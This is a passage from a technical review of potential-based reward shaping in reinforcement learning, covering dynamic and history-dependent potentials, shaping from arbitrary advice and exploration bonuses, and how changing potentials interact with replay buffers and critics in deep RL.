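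According to Bahrpeyma, only a fixed schedule or an adequate summary will typically give a guarantee that is checkable in the original task. The other cases are harder to use. Of these, the learner's internal quantities matter most for current methods, because many potentials come from the agent's own value estimates. The enlarged state then includes every relevant table entry or network weight. It is enormous, differs between learners and changes during training. Bahrpeyma does not establish that this state forms a stationary process, one whose rules stay the same over time, as standard results require. Even if it does, a guarantee about policies that can use all those numbers does not imply that the optimal policies of the original task stay the same.

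Freezing such a potential during each episode removes part of the difficulty. The learner's estimates then cannot affect the potential until the episode ends, so within an episode m has the same potential whichever route the agent takes to it. The stored values may still lag behind when the potential changes between episodes.

If the potential depends on the full history and no shorter summary can replace it, no finite enlargement of the state makes the shaped problem a Markov decision process. The guarantee then applies to histories rather than to states. A history covering all of training never repeats, so a table with one entry per history would never use the same entry twice. An agent can therefore learn only by treating some histories as alike.

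The guarantee itself fails when a potential uses information from the future. In Bahrpeyma's case, a program uses later data to recompute a state's potential on arrival but not its potential on departure, so the two no longer cancel. Even if they matched, the guarantee could fail if a potential depended on actions the agent had yet to take. In the example with two routes, suppose a program waits until the episode ends, then sets the start's potential to 1 if the agent chose b and 0 if it chose a, with all other potentials at 0. The shaped return is 0 for a and 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 for b, so the order reverses even for whole returns. The proof treats the starting potential as a constant because the agent cannot influence it, but here the agent can. Enlarging the state does not help, because a state cannot include a choice the agent has not yet made.

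### A revised potential or a richer state?

In the example with two routes, the potential is 1 after a and 0 after b throughout training. It appears to vary only because the learner's state leaves out something the potential depends on.

Bahrpeyma distinguishes potentials whose rule a program revises during training from those whose rule stays fixed while its input changes. The second kind includes potentials that depend on the current step of a plan or on a belief, and potentials defined on a reward machine, a small diagram of the task's stages that records which stage the agent has reached. The 1999 theorem already covers this second kind if the state includes the plan step, the belief or the stage, although such potentials are often described as dynamic.

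In 2012 Devlin and Kudenko cited a plan-based system from 2008 as a case where the agent found an optimal policy without a guarantee that its potential would converge. Bahrpeyma classifies that system's potential as fixed, with the plan step as its input. If so, the system's success provides little evidence about potentials that a program revises during training.

The distinction also affects how to repair a learner. If the potential is a fixed rule on a richer state, giving the learner the same input solves the problem permanently. If a program keeps revising the rule, the learner's stored values go out of date after each revision, and no fixed list of extra inputs prevents this. Some systems do both; for example, a planner might refine its belief while recomputing the potential from it.

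### Potentials over everything the agent knows

*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) uses the full history as the state and proves what the guarantee means in that case. Its setting is the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, in which the agent starts with only a prior probability for each of the several decision processes it might be in. The agent's state consists of its physical state and every state, action and reward it has observed so far. Apart from random numbers, everything a learner stores is computed from this history, so a potential over histories can depend on the learner's estimates, memory or current policy.

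In this setting, a policy is a rule for choosing an action after any history, so it is a learning algorithm. The Bayes-optimal policy has the highest expected return over the possible worlds, including the rewards it collects while it is still learning.

The paper illustrates this with a caterpillar that hatches on a weed. Eating there gives a reward of 21 per step. Moving to or from a nearby bush gives a reward of −5, and there is a 10% chance that the bush gives 150 per step; otherwise it gives nothing. With γ = 0.95, staying on the weed forever is worth 420, while going to the bush and staying there regardless is worth only 280 on average. Trying the bush and returning if it has no food is worth about 600. A learner that compares only fixed plans, and so ignores the option to return, never visits the bush.

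Lidayan and colleagues divide the value of the agent's state into two parts. The value of opportunity is what the physical state would be worth if the agent had learned nothing. The value of information is what the agent's experience adds to that. An ordinary potential can reward the agent for being in a promising place, while a potential over histories can also reward it for having learned something useful. The shaping reward has the familiar form, with histories in place of states:

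F(h_t) = γφ(h_t) − φ(h_(t−1))

Here h_t is the history up to step t and φ is the potential.

### An exact guarantee for learning algorithms

The exact guarantee is for meta-reinforcement learning, in which an outer learner adjusts a learning algorithm over many tasks so that it learns well on new ones. Lidayan and colleagues prove that shaping with a potential that depends on the history never changes which algorithms are Bayes-optimal, and that no other form of shaping reward guarantees this for every possible set of worlds.

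The safety proof again uses the telescoping sum. Shaping lowers the expected return of every learning algorithm by the same amount, φ(h₀), the potential before the first action.

The proof of the converse constructs a world in which any departure from the potential-based form changes which move is best. Suppose a shaping reward exceeds that form by Δ on some move. The agent is given an alternative move with Δ/2 more task reward. The alternative is better by Δ/2 without shaping, but worse by Δ/2 with it. This world has no uncertainty, so the restriction applies even when there is nothing to learn about the world.

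Only the outer learner receives the shaping reward, while the algorithm being trained observes only task rewards. The paper does not count the shaping rule's output as new information about the world, because the rule is known in advance.

The result also holds approximately for algorithms that maximise the return over only k steps. If potentials are at most φ_max in size and task rewards at most R_max, the loss compared with the Bayes-optimal algorithm is at most

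2γᵏ(φ_max + R_max γ/(1 − γ))

With γ = 0.95, k = 100, φ_max = 10 and R_max = 1, this is about 0.34. The potential accounts for about 0.12, and the rest comes from ignoring task rewards after step 100.

Lidayan and colleagues tested the exact result on slot machines with two arms. One arm paid out with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, assigned at random, and the agent had ten pulls. The agent was a recurrent neural network, which can retain information from earlier pulls, so it could in principle distinguish histories. Without shaping, it explored too much at first and gradually learned to stop. The researchers then set the potential to the number of times the agent had pulled the first arm to pay out, and to zero after the last pull.

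Over ten training runs, the agent with this shaping exploited a winning arm sooner and still learned the optimal strategy. An agent that received the same count directly as a reward never learned the optimal strategy. If the worse arm paid out first, continuing to pull it earned the most total reward, however rarely it paid out afterwards. Both agents received the same information, and only the form of the extra reward differed.

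A Bayes-optimal algorithm does not always find the best policy for the world it is in, because finding it may require giving up too much reward. If the caterpillar's γ is 0.5 instead of 0.95, staying on the weed is worth 42 and trying the bush about 14. The Bayes-optimal caterpillar then never tries the bush, even in the one world in ten where it would be far better off there. The exact theorem preserves this behaviour. Someone training an agent on a single task usually wants the best final policy instead, and the paper has a weaker guarantee for that.

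### A weaker guarantee for ordinary learning

In ordinary training, the agent repeats a task and keeps what it learns from one episode to the next. A potential that measures its knowledge should therefore not return to zero at the end of each episode, as the usual rule for terminal potentials requires. Lidayan and colleagues leave it where it is and accept the leftover term. If an episode starts at training step t and lasts N steps, shaping adds

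γᴺφ(h_(t+N)) − φ(h_t)

The potential φ(h_t) is fixed before the episode begins, but the agent can raise φ(h_(t+N)) by discovering more. While there is still much to discover, the agent may therefore have an incentive to explore at the expense of the task.

The theorem limits this incentive by requiring a bounded potential that never falls during training. The potential's total rise is then limited, so for any tolerance ε there is a point after which it rises by less than ε in total over the rest of training. From then on, a policy that maximises the shaped return has an original return within ε of the best possible. The theorem does not specify when that point comes or guarantee that the learning algorithm will find such a policy.

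The requirement that the potential never falls excludes the example with two routes, where it falls from 1 in m to 0 at the end. It also makes errors of this kind shrink over time. Once the potential has nearly stopped rising, it is almost the same whichever route the learner takes, so even a learner with one value per state makes only small errors of this kind.

In a simple test, an agent chooses among 100 levers. One lever gives a reward of 10 and the rest give nothing. The potential is the number of different levers the agent has tried, so it never goes down and can't exceed 100. In 32 training runs with a deep Q-network, a neural-network version of Q-learning, agents with this shaping tried more levers on average than unshaped agents and still learned to pull the rewarded lever every time. Agents that instead got a bonus for variety in their last ten pulls kept switching between the rewarded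 lever and others, because they could keep earning the bonus.

The proof also requires all episodes to have the same length, because a positive leftover term, like any positive terminal potential, rewards finishing sooner. For episodes that end early, the paper proposes adding up the shaping rewards that would have followed if the episode had continued with nothing new to learn, and giving the total at the final step. With a maximum of 200 steps, this means multiplying the last potential by γ once for each remaining step.

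They used this correction in Mountain Car, a standard test in which a car must rock back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to climb out. Each step gives a reward of −1, and an episode ends at the goal or after 200 steps. The researchers compared three ways of rewarding distance from the bottom of the valley, with ten training runs for each:

| Extra reward | Result |
|---|---|
| The current distance, added directly | The agent learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus |
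| Potential-based shaping with the current distance | The optimal policy stayed the same, but learning was no faster |
| Potential-based shaping with a smoothed maximum of the distances reached so far | The agent learned to reach the goal sooner |

The current distance falls whenever the car rolls back, so shaping with it penalises a movement the car needs to make. The authors suggest this may be why it did not help. The maximum distance never falls, even when the car rolls back. It depends on past positions, so it isn't a function of the car's current state, but it is bounded by the width of the track.

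A third experiment combined a potential over histories with a fixed potential over states. It recreated the "noisy TV" problem, in which a curious agent keeps watching a screen because it can never predict the next image. The world had eight states in a row, with the task reward at the far end and an action near the start that moved the agent at random between two states. With a sufficiently large bonus for wrong predictions, the agent reliably learned to stay near the start and collect the bonus.

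They then replaced the bonus with two potentials. The first was a fixed model's prediction error in each state, which stayed constant during training. The second was a smoothed maximum of the accuracy that the agent's own model had reached on a fixed set of moves. Watching the screen could not raise that accuracy indefinitely. Over 20 training runs, agents with both potentials found the task reward sooner than unshaped agents and did not get stuck.

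However, the researchers set the fixed model's errors by hand to 0 at the start, 1 in the next three states and 3 in the remaining four, so that potential pointed towards the task reward. The accuracy potential also helped when used alone. This is better evidence for shaping based on what the agent has learned, but it comes from a world with only eight states.

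## Can any reward or advice be turned into a safe potential?

People often know something useful about a task without being able to rate its states. Someone who can't say how promising each position of a cart and pole is may still know that the cart should move the way the pole leans, and can reward the agent for that. Exploration bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states, also come as rewards rather than potentials. Lidayan and colleagues designed new potentials by hand to make a curiosity bonus safe. Several other researchers have looked for a general way to convert any extra reward into one that leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

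### Giving actions a potential

Advice usually concerns actions, so Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan proposed in 2003 to give a potential to each pair of state and action. This is potential-based advice. If the agent takes action a in state s, arrives in s' and then takes action a', the shaping reward is

F(s,a,s',a') = γΦ(s',a') − Φ(s,a)

The sum along a path telescopes as before, but the potential it leaves behind now depends on the first action:

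Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s,a)

This can reverse the order of two actions. If their Q-values are 5 and 7 and their potentials are 1 and 4, their shaped values are 4 and 3. The agent therefore has to add the potentials back, which restores the values 5 and 7, and take the action with the highest Q'(s,a) + Φ(s,a).

The advice still affects learning after this correction. Sarsa shows why most easily. It works like Q-learning, except that its target uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next. Let Z = Q' + Φ be the quantity the agent uses to choose. When Φ is fixed, each update changes Z(s,a) by

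α[r + γZ(s',a') − Z(s,a)]

where r is the task reward. This is the ordinary update without shaping. If the table for Q' starts at zero, Z starts at Φ, so the recommended actions begin with a higher value. Like a fixed potential over states, fixed advice is a head start.

However, it can be hard to write advice in this form. In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues give the example of an expert who wants to encourage the same action in two states and gives that action a potential of 1 in both. If the action leads from the first state to the second and the agent repeats it there, the shaping reward without discounting is 1 − 1 = 0, so the encouragement disappears. The expert can't foresee this without knowing how the states connect.

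### Learning a potential from the advice

In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed to let the expert specify the reward itself and have a program find the potential. Their method is dynamic potential-based advice (DPBA). The expert supplies any bounded advice reward A(s,a), such as 1 for a recommended action and 0 for any other. Alongside its ordinary Q-table, the agent keeps a second table, Φ(s,a), and trains it on the advice with the sign reversed. After each move it makes two calculations:

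1. It updates the second table: Φ(s,a) ← Φ(s,a) + β[−A(s,a) + γΦ(s',a') − Φ(s,a)], where β is that table's learning rate.
2. It computes the shaping reward, γΦ_(t+1)(s',a') − Φ_t(s,a), from the new and old versions of the table, and adds it to the task reward in the update for Q.

The sign is reversed because the shaping formula subtracts the potential of the action the agent has just taken. Once the second table has settled for a given policy, each entry equals its average target:

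Φ(s,a) = −A(s,a) + γE[Φ(s',a')]

Here E is the average over the next states and actions. Rearranging gives γE[Φ(s',a')] − Φ(s,a) = A(s,a), so the shaping reward equals the advice on average. On a single move, it differs from the advice by γ times the difference between the actual next pair's potential and the average potential. As a check, if the advice is 1 on every step forever and γ = 0.9, every potential settles at −10 and the shaping reward is 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1.

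The agent learns the Q table and the potential table at the same time, and its policy changes as it learns. For the potential to keep up, Harutyunyan and colleagues require the learning rate for Q to become vanishingly small compared with β, the learning rate for the potential.

They argued for policy invariance by summing the shaping rewards from the start of training, which leaves −Φ₀(s,a), the initial potential of the first action. They concluded that the agent only has to add back Φ₀. If the second table starts at zero, there is nothing to add back, so the agent can choose the action with the highest shaped value.

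One test of DPBA used a 20-by-20 grid, with the goal in the corner opposite the start and advice of 1 for every move right or down. An agent that received this advice directly as a reward did worse as training went on, because it learned to collect the advice forever without reaching the goal. With DPBA, the agent learned much faster than it did without advice. In a cart-pole task, where the agent had to keep a pole upright on a moving cart for up to 10,000 steps, DPBA did better than no advice, the same advice added directly to the reward, and two other kinds of shaping. Each comparison used 50 runs of 100 episodes.

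### Which potential the agent has to add back

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, showed that the invariance argument is wrong. An agent choosing an action at time t compares the returns from time t onwards. Adding up the shaping rewards from that point gives

Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ_t(s,a)

The agent therefore has to add back the current potential, Φ_t. The initial potential is the right correction only for the first action of training. This would not matter for potentials over states, because Φ_t(s) is the same for every action, so Devlin and Kudenko's 2012 theorem is unaffected.

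DPBA's two goals also conflict. Once the second table has converged, −Φ(s,a) is the discounted total of all future advice. The shaped value Q − Φ is then the value of the task plus the value of the advice, so an agent that does not add Φ back maximises their sum. This is the same as adding the advice directly to the reward, which DPBA was supposed to improve on. DPBA did avoid the trap in the grid world, but the equality holds only after Φ has converged, and 100 episodes may have been too few for that.

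Behboudian and colleagues demonstrate the failure in a grid of four squares. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, all other moves give 0, γ is 0.3, and the advice adds 1 for each move away from the goal. An agent next to the goal can finish and receive 1, or it can repeatedly step away and come back, which collects advice worth 1 + 0.3² + 0.3⁴ + …, or about 1.10.

| Choice next to the goal | Task value | Value of future advice | Shaped value | Shaped value plus current Φ |
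|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the goal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Keep stepping away and back | 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 |

In their experiment, which averaged results over 50 runs, the DPBA agent did not learn the shortest route, even when its initial rate of random actions was raised from 10% to 30% or 50%. An agent that added back the current potential did learn it. The flaw also affects later methods that reuse DPBA, including some that learn from demonstrations.

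### Why the corrected version learns slowly

The researchers then reversed the advice so that it rewarded moves towards the goal. The corrected agent still found the best route, but took longer than an agent with no advice.

Good advice can slow learning from the first update. Suppose both tables start at zero, β is 0.1, and the agent takes a recommended action with an advice reward of 1. The potential of that action falls to −0.1. The shaping reward is still zero, because it uses the action's old potential and the next action's potential, which are both zero, so the shaped Q-value also stays at zero. When the agent next compares its options in that state, it adds the potential of −0.1 back to the Q-value, and the recommended action ranks below every action it hasn't tried.

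The same lag continues through training. The agent has already learned from shaping rewards that used older potentials, while the correction uses the latest one. Good advice makes the potentials more and more negative, so the correction subtracts more than the shaping has added. Once both tables have settled, the correction removes the advice exactly, leaving the agent with the plain task values. A fixed potential gives an agent a head start, but the DPBA potential doesn't because it starts at zero.

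### Fading advice out of the agent's choices

Behboudian and colleagues propose to leave the reward alone and use the advice only when the agent chooses an action. In policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), the agent learns Q from the task reward and Φ from the negated advice, as two separate tables. When it wants the best action, it takes the one with the highest value of

Q(s,a) − ξΦ(s,a)

Since −Φ is the value of future advice, this favours recommended actions. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode, where C is a constant the designer picks, until it reaches zero. Once ξ is zero, the agent learns as an ordinary learner would from an unusual starting table, and it converges under the usual conditions if it keeps exploring enough.

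In PIES, the weight on the advice never enters the reward, so the agent cannot gain by waiting, as it could if a shaping reward faded during an episode. The advice also takes effect as soon as the second table contains anything, without first passing through the Q-values.

In the four-square grid, the PIES agent found the shortest route with bad advice and learned slightly faster with good advice. It also learned faster than an unadvised agent in the 20-by-20 grid and in cart-pole. However, the researchers tuned C separately in each case. In the four-square grid, they removed bad advice after 5 episodes and good advice after 50. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good can't choose C this way. The guarantee holds for any C, but the time the agent loses to bad advice depends on C.

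### Taking an exploration bonus back at the end

Advice tends to stay the same during training, but exploration bonuses usually change because they depend on what the agent has already seen. In random network distillation (RND), one neural network learns to predict the output of another whose weights are random and fixed, and the bonus is the prediction error. The error is large in unfamiliar states and shrinks as the agent returns to them.

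Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, start from a more general condition for safety. In an episode of N moves, shaping changes the return from step t onwards by

γ^(N−t)Φ_N − Φ_t

Grześ made the first term harmless by setting the terminal potential to zero. The second term is harmless in the usual proof because it does not depend on the current action. Forbes and colleagues observe that both terms may depend on the action as long as their expected sum does not.

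Their method, PBIM, uses this freedom. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) presented an earlier version. Let b_t be the exploration bonus at step t. The agent receives the bonus as usual on every move except the last. On the last move, it receives

F_(N−1) = −Σ b_n / γ^(N−1−n)

with the sum running over all earlier steps n. This takes back every bonus from the episode, each enlarged to make up for the discounting in between. With γ = 0.9 and a bonus of 1 on each of the first three moves of a four-move episode, the agent loses about 3.72 on the fourth. Discounted to the start, the bonuses are worth 2.71 and so is the loss.

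The underlying potential is minus the discounted total of future bonuses. The program doesn't need to predict that total, because the discounted difference between two successive potentials equals the current bonus. For an agent at step t, the future bonuses and their later removal cancel. Only the removal of bonuses from before step t remains, and it is the same for every action because the agent can no longer change it.

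The proof requires that episodes end, since otherwise there is no last move, and that the bonus at each step not depend on actions the agent takes later. RND and most other exploration bonuses meet the second condition, but "empowerment", which rewards states according to how much the agent's future actions can influence what happens, generally does not.

If all bonuses are positive, the large loss at the end can make the agent learn early in training that the last part of an episode is bad, which is unhelpful when the goal is there. To avoid this, a normalised version subtracts the average bonus from each one before applying the same rule. Forbes and colleagues report that their conversions kept agents from settling on worse policies in two small test environments, a grid with a locked door and a walk along a cliff, and sometimes sped up learning.

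They see the long delay before the loss as an advantage, because the agent can follow the bonuses for a while before learning that they are worth nothing in the end. But the delay can do lasting harm to a learner that bootstraps from one value per state. If actions a and b both lead to state m, and the agent gets a bonus of 1 for a and none for b, PBIM produces the same shaping rewards as the earlier example with two routes. In that example, the learner keeps preferring the worse action however long it trains.

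Bahrpeyma's review lists PBIM's guarantee as holding over the original states, but its analysis of history-dependent potentials implies that a one-step learner would need more information than the original state. If the bonus depends only on the current move, the learner needs just one extra number, the amount of bonus still to be taken back. In practice, novelty bonuses shrink during training, and the error from leaving out this information shrinks with them.

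### Taking it back sooner

The end of the episode is only one possible time to remove a bonus. Generalised reward matching, from the same paper, lets the designer choose the timing:

F_t = b_t − Σ m(t,i) b_i / γ^(t−i)

The sum runs over all steps i up to t, and m(t,i) is the fraction of bonus i that the agent loses at step t. This is safe if the fractions for each bonus add up to 1 by the end of the episode and the agent loses no part of a bonus before receiving it. The bonuses must still not depend on later actions. PBIM is the case where every fraction is 1 on the last move and 0 before it. If the agent loses each bonus in the step it receives it, no bonus is left and the agent learns without shaping. Forbes and colleagues prove that every reward of this form is potential-based, and that every potential-based reward that preserves the optimal policies has this form.

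If the agent loses each bonus one step after receiving it, the shaping reward becomes b_t − b_(t−1)/γ. This is potential-based shaping, where the potential on arriving in a state is the latest bonus divided by γ. The same potential applies when the agent leaves that state, as matched pairing requires, and the potential after the last move is zero.

### A long game with few rewards

In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent must make a long series of correct moves before it scores, so exploration bonuses matter much more than in small grids. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the earlier methods on this game with RND bonuses. None of them did better than plain RND, which doesn't guarantee that the optimal policy is preserved.

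PBIM never scored a point, though each version had only one run. The cause was the division by powers of γ. With γ = 0.99, taking back a bonus of 1 requires a penalty of 2.7 after 100 steps, but about 23,000 after 1,000 steps. Penalties this large at the end of long episodes stopped the agent from learning anything else.

Generalised reward matching worked best when the agent lost each bonus after a single step, but both the plain and the normalised version were still significantly worse than RND, with ten runs of each. PIES, adapted so that its weight multiplied the RND bonus, did well at first. Its performance fell sharply as the weight approached zero halfway through training, and never recovered. The agent seems to need the bonuses throughout training on this game, but PIES can guarantee the optimal policies only by removing the bonuses.

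### Correcting the bonus with the agent's own estimates

The three methods above either guarantee that the bonuses cannot favour one action over another in the long run or remove the bonuses. The new method, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), allows bonuses to favour some actions in the long run. It changes a bonus only when the bonus would make an action that is worse than the agent's current policy look at least as good as that policy, or make a better action look worse.

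To do this, the agent keeps separate estimates for the task reward and the bonuses. Let V_E and Q_E be the values from the task reward, V_I the value from the bonuses, and b the bonus for the current move to s'. The first step is to compute the gap

g = V_E − Q_E + V_I − γV_I(s') − b

This is the total value of following the current policy minus the total value of the action. ADOPS then adds a correction to the bonus:

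- If Q_E < V_E, the correction is the smaller of 0 and g − ε, where ε is a tiny positive number.
- If Q_E ≥ V_E, the correction is the larger of 0 and g.

In a state where V_E is 10 and V_I is 2, the current policy is worth 12 in total. Three possible actions show what the rule does:

| Q_E | Bonus | γV_I(s') | Total before | Correction | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 1.5 | 13.5 | −1.5 − ε | 12 − ε |
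| 9 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| 10.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 11 | 1 | 12 |

The first action is worse for the task but has a large bonus, so ADOPS cuts the bonus until the action is just below the current policy. The second is already below the current policy, so it keeps its bonus. The third is better for the task, so ADOPS raises its bonus until it ties with the current policy.

ADOPS doesn't need episodes to end, and its bonus may depend on later actions. Forbes and colleagues also prove that it can produce shaping rewards that no difference of potentials can match. This is compatible with the 1999 converse, which concerns designers who know nothing about the environment. ADOPS uses value estimates that the agent has learned from the environment, and the proof assumes that these are correct. An ideal version would use the values of an optimal policy, but finding those amounts to solving the task.

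The proof also needs an assumption about the learning algorithm, because the rule compares each action only with the current policy. Suppose two actions are worth 10.5 and 11 in task reward, and the first has a much larger bonus. Both are better than the current policy's value of 10, so the correction leaves the first ahead. If the agent settles on the first action, V_E rises to 10.5 and the correction lifts the second to at least a tie. If the agent settles on the second, the correction puts the first strictly below it. Forbes and colleagues call the policy that takes the first action unstable and assume that the algorithm never converges to such a policy, since any exploration nearby should reveal the better one.

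Value estimates are poor early in training, so the researchers also tested ADOPES, a variant that raises the weight of the correction from 0 (the ordinary RND bonus) to 1 (the fully corrected bonus). A third version also halved the bonus. With 20 runs each, all three scored significantly higher than PIES and improved on generalised reward matching and PBIM.

The advantage over plain RND is less certain. All three versions had higher average scores, but only ADOPES was significantly better, with p = 0.038, which is weak evidence when three versions are compared. The version with half the bonus learned fastest, which suggests the standard RND bonus is too large for this game. The main comparison has no plain RND agent with half the bonus, so some of the improvement could come from smaller bonuses.

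### Learning how much of the advice to use

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, don't try to make the extra reward safe for every task. Their method, BiPaRS, learns from the task reward how much weight to give to it. The agent trains on

R(s,a) + z(s,a)F(s,a)

where F is any given shaping reward and z is a weight that can differ for each state and action. The weight can also be negative, which turns a penalty into a reward. Training alternates between two levels. At the lower level, the agent improves its policy on the combined reward. At the upper level, the program adjusts z so that the resulting policy earns more task reward.

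The upper level requires an estimate of how a change in the weights would change the policy, and Hu and colleagues propose three approximations. The first gives the weights to the policy as an extra input, so the program can calculate directly how the policy responds to them. The second estimates how different weights would have changed the latest policy update. The third also accounts for earlier updates.

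They tested BiPaRS on a version of cart-pole in which an episode lasts at most 200 steps and the only task reward is −1 if the pole falls. With helpful advice, the average weight rose from 1 to as much as 1.8. They then tried harmful advice, a penalty of 0.1 for every action that reduced the pole's tilt. Agents that used this advice directly or through DPBA did poorly throughout, the latter as expected from the work of Behboudian and colleagues. BiPaRS learned negative weights, and when the force on the cart could take any value, two of its three versions balanced the pole for about 180 steps and the third for about 130.

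A single weight for all states and actions worked even better when the advice was entirely good or entirely bad. Separate weights helped when the researchers made the advice good for a pole leaning right and bad for a pole leaning left.

Hu and colleagues derive a formula for adjusting the weights but don't prove policy invariance. Because the method makes approximate, local adjustments, the weights may settle at values that favour a worse policy. The method also depends on the task reward to tell good advice from bad. Every fall in cart-pole provides that information, but in a game like *Montezuma's Revenge*, the upper level would have nothing to learn from until the agent scored.

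## What goes wrong when changing potentials meet deep reinforcement learning?

The theorems on shaping compare policies by their returns and don't cover how the agent finds a policy. A deep reinforcement-learning system finds one through several approximations. A neural network called the critic replaces the table of Q-values, and because all states share its weights, an update for one state also changes the values of others. A delayed copy of the critic, the target network, supplies the next-state value in each target, so the targets don't shift with every update. The critic trains on random samples of past moves from a replay buffer. Many programs also rescale the rewards as training goes on.

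As Bahrpeyma points out, Devlin and Kudenko's 2012 theorem covers none of this.

### Three ways to score an old move

A replay buffer contains moves that the agent made under many versions of the potential. When the critic trains on one of these moves, the program can use the shaping reward the agent originally received, recompute it with the current potentials of both states, or refresh only one of the two potentials. The third option can easily happen by accident, for example if the program stores a state's potential when the agent leaves it but looks up the next state's potential only when it samples the move.

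Suppose an agent goes from s₀ through s₁ and s₂ to the end of an episode, with no discounting. The three states have potentials of 2, 4 and 6 when the agent arrives in them, but 1, 5 and 9 by the time the critic trains on these moves. The potential at the end of the episode is always 0.

| Move | Original reward | Both potentials recomputed | Only the arrival potential refreshed |
|---|---|---|---|
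| s₀ to s₁ | 4 − 2 = 2 | 5 − 1 = 4 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| s₁ to s₂ | 6 − 4 = 2 | 9 − 5 = 4 | 9 − 4 = 5 |
| s₂ to the end | 0 − 6 = −6 | 0 − 9 = −9 | 0 − 6 = −6 |
| Sum | −2 | −1 | 2 |

The sum should be minus the potential of s₀, whatever the route. It is −2 with the original rewards, which use the old potential of s₀, and −1 with the recomputed rewards, which use the current one. Refreshing only the arrival potentials makes the sum depend on the route. The potential of s₁ is then added as 5 but subtracted as 4, and that of s₂ is added as 9 but subtracted as 6, so the agent gains 4 in shaping reward by passing through them. A direct move from s₀ to the end would still have a shaping reward of −2, so the agent would prefer the longer route even if the direct one earned 3 more in task reward.

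The two sound choices rely on different theorems. The original rewards follow the matched-pairing rule, so the 2012 theorem applies. Recomputing both potentials with the current version treats that version as if it had always been used, so the 1999 theorem for fixed potentials applies until the next revision.

### Why the sound choices still mislead the critic

The original rewards add up correctly along the path the agent took, but a replay sample mixes moves from different times. This causes the same averaging error as two routes to one state, except that the mismatch comes from old and new versions of the potential. Suppose half of the stored visits to s₁ were recorded when its potential was 4, and half when it was 8. The average penalty for leaving is 6, so the critic's estimates are 2 too low for early moves into s₁ and 2 too high for recent ones. If the agent tried one action mostly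 in the early period and another mostly in the recent one, the second looks better by up to 4, even if both lead to s₁ with the same task reward. The error goes away only after the potential settles and the old moves leave the buffer.

Recomputing both potentials removes this error, because all the stored moves then use the same version. But each revision changes the values that the critic should learn. When the potential of s₁ rises from 4 to 9, the reward for moving into s₁ rises by 5 and the correct value of every action in s₁ falls by 5. The reward changes at once, but the critic lowers its values only gradually. Until it catches up, the target for a move into s₁ is up to 5 too high, which draws the agent towards s₁. A fall in the potential has the opposite effect.

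The target network prolongs the error. If it moves 0.5% of the way towards the critic at each update, half of an outdated value remains after 138 updates, even if the critic corrected the value immediately. In Bahrpeyma's description, the learner faces a sequence of fixed-potential problems. These all have the same optimal policies, but the critic has to learn new values for each.

A potential computed from the critic's own estimates tightens this loop, since every update to the critic also changes the reward. In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) prove that one such method converges when the values are stored in a table, and report faster training on Atari games with neural networks. So a moving target doesn't necessarily prevent learning, although the proofs don't extend to neural networks.

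### No direct test of replay

It is not known which way of scoring old moves works best in practice. Bahrpeyma's review, which covers work up to August 2026, found no controlled study that isolates this choice, though its search was not systematic. The vision-language system in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* recomputes its stored shaping rewards after each revision, but none of the paper's ablations tests the effect of doing so. The paper also acknowledges that frequent changes "may hinder convergence".

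The nearest evidence comes from systems that learn the task reward itself from human judgements. *PEBBLE* (2021) describes a system that rescores all the agent's past experience whenever its reward model changes, and reports that this stabilises learning and gives large gains. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists rescoring as a way to make value-based methods work with changing rewards. In an ablation on a simulated walking task, *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) kept the rewards for poor-quality moves at zero throughout training instead of rescoring them, and performance was worse.

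These results may not carry over to potentials. Rescoring an outdated task reward corrects a mistake if that reward encouraged the wrong goal, whereas an outdated shaping reward cancels along its path just as well as a new one, so there is less to correct. The ablation is even less comparable, because its zeros were placeholders and not the output of an earlier reward model.

### Remedies and their costs

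Bahrpeyma suggests changing the potential only at set times and emptying the buffer at each change. All the stored moves then use the same version of the potential, which prevents both mismatches between potentials and averaging over old versions. However, emptying the buffer discards data. If a program changes the potential every 10,000 moves and its buffer can hold a million, the buffer is never more than 1% full. Keeping the old moves but sampling them less often loses less data, but it brings back some of the error.

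Emptying the buffer doesn't reset the critic, whose value estimates still reflect the previous potential. The target network is also out of date unless the program refreshes it on the same schedule. The critic therefore needs time to adjust after each revision of the potential, and frequent revisions may not leave it enough.

Another remedy is to let the potential change only slowly. If a state's potential changes by at most d per step and the buffer covers N steps, its stored values differ by at most dN. Even a change of one millionth per step can add up to 1 over a buffer of a million steps, and in many tasks 1 is the entire reward for reaching the goal. The potential changes in order to pass on what the system has learned, and slowing it delays this. If a program refreshes the potential at only one end of each move, slower change makes the error smaller but doesn't restore the guarantee.

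On-policy algorithms avoid the storage problem because they train on moves from the current policy and then discard them. The survey reports an argument that these policy-gradient methods suit changing rewards better than value-based ones. But on-policy algorithms need much more experience, which is why the system in *PEBBLE* uses a replay buffer. Most of them also train a critic, whose targets still change when the potential does.

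### Returns that span several moves

Many algorithms use multi-step returns, which add up the rewards of several successive moves before bootstrapping. With matched pairing, all the potentials in this sum cancel except those of the first and last states. In the example above, the first two original rewards add up to 6 − 2 = 4, and the first two recomputed rewards add up to 9 − 1 = 8.

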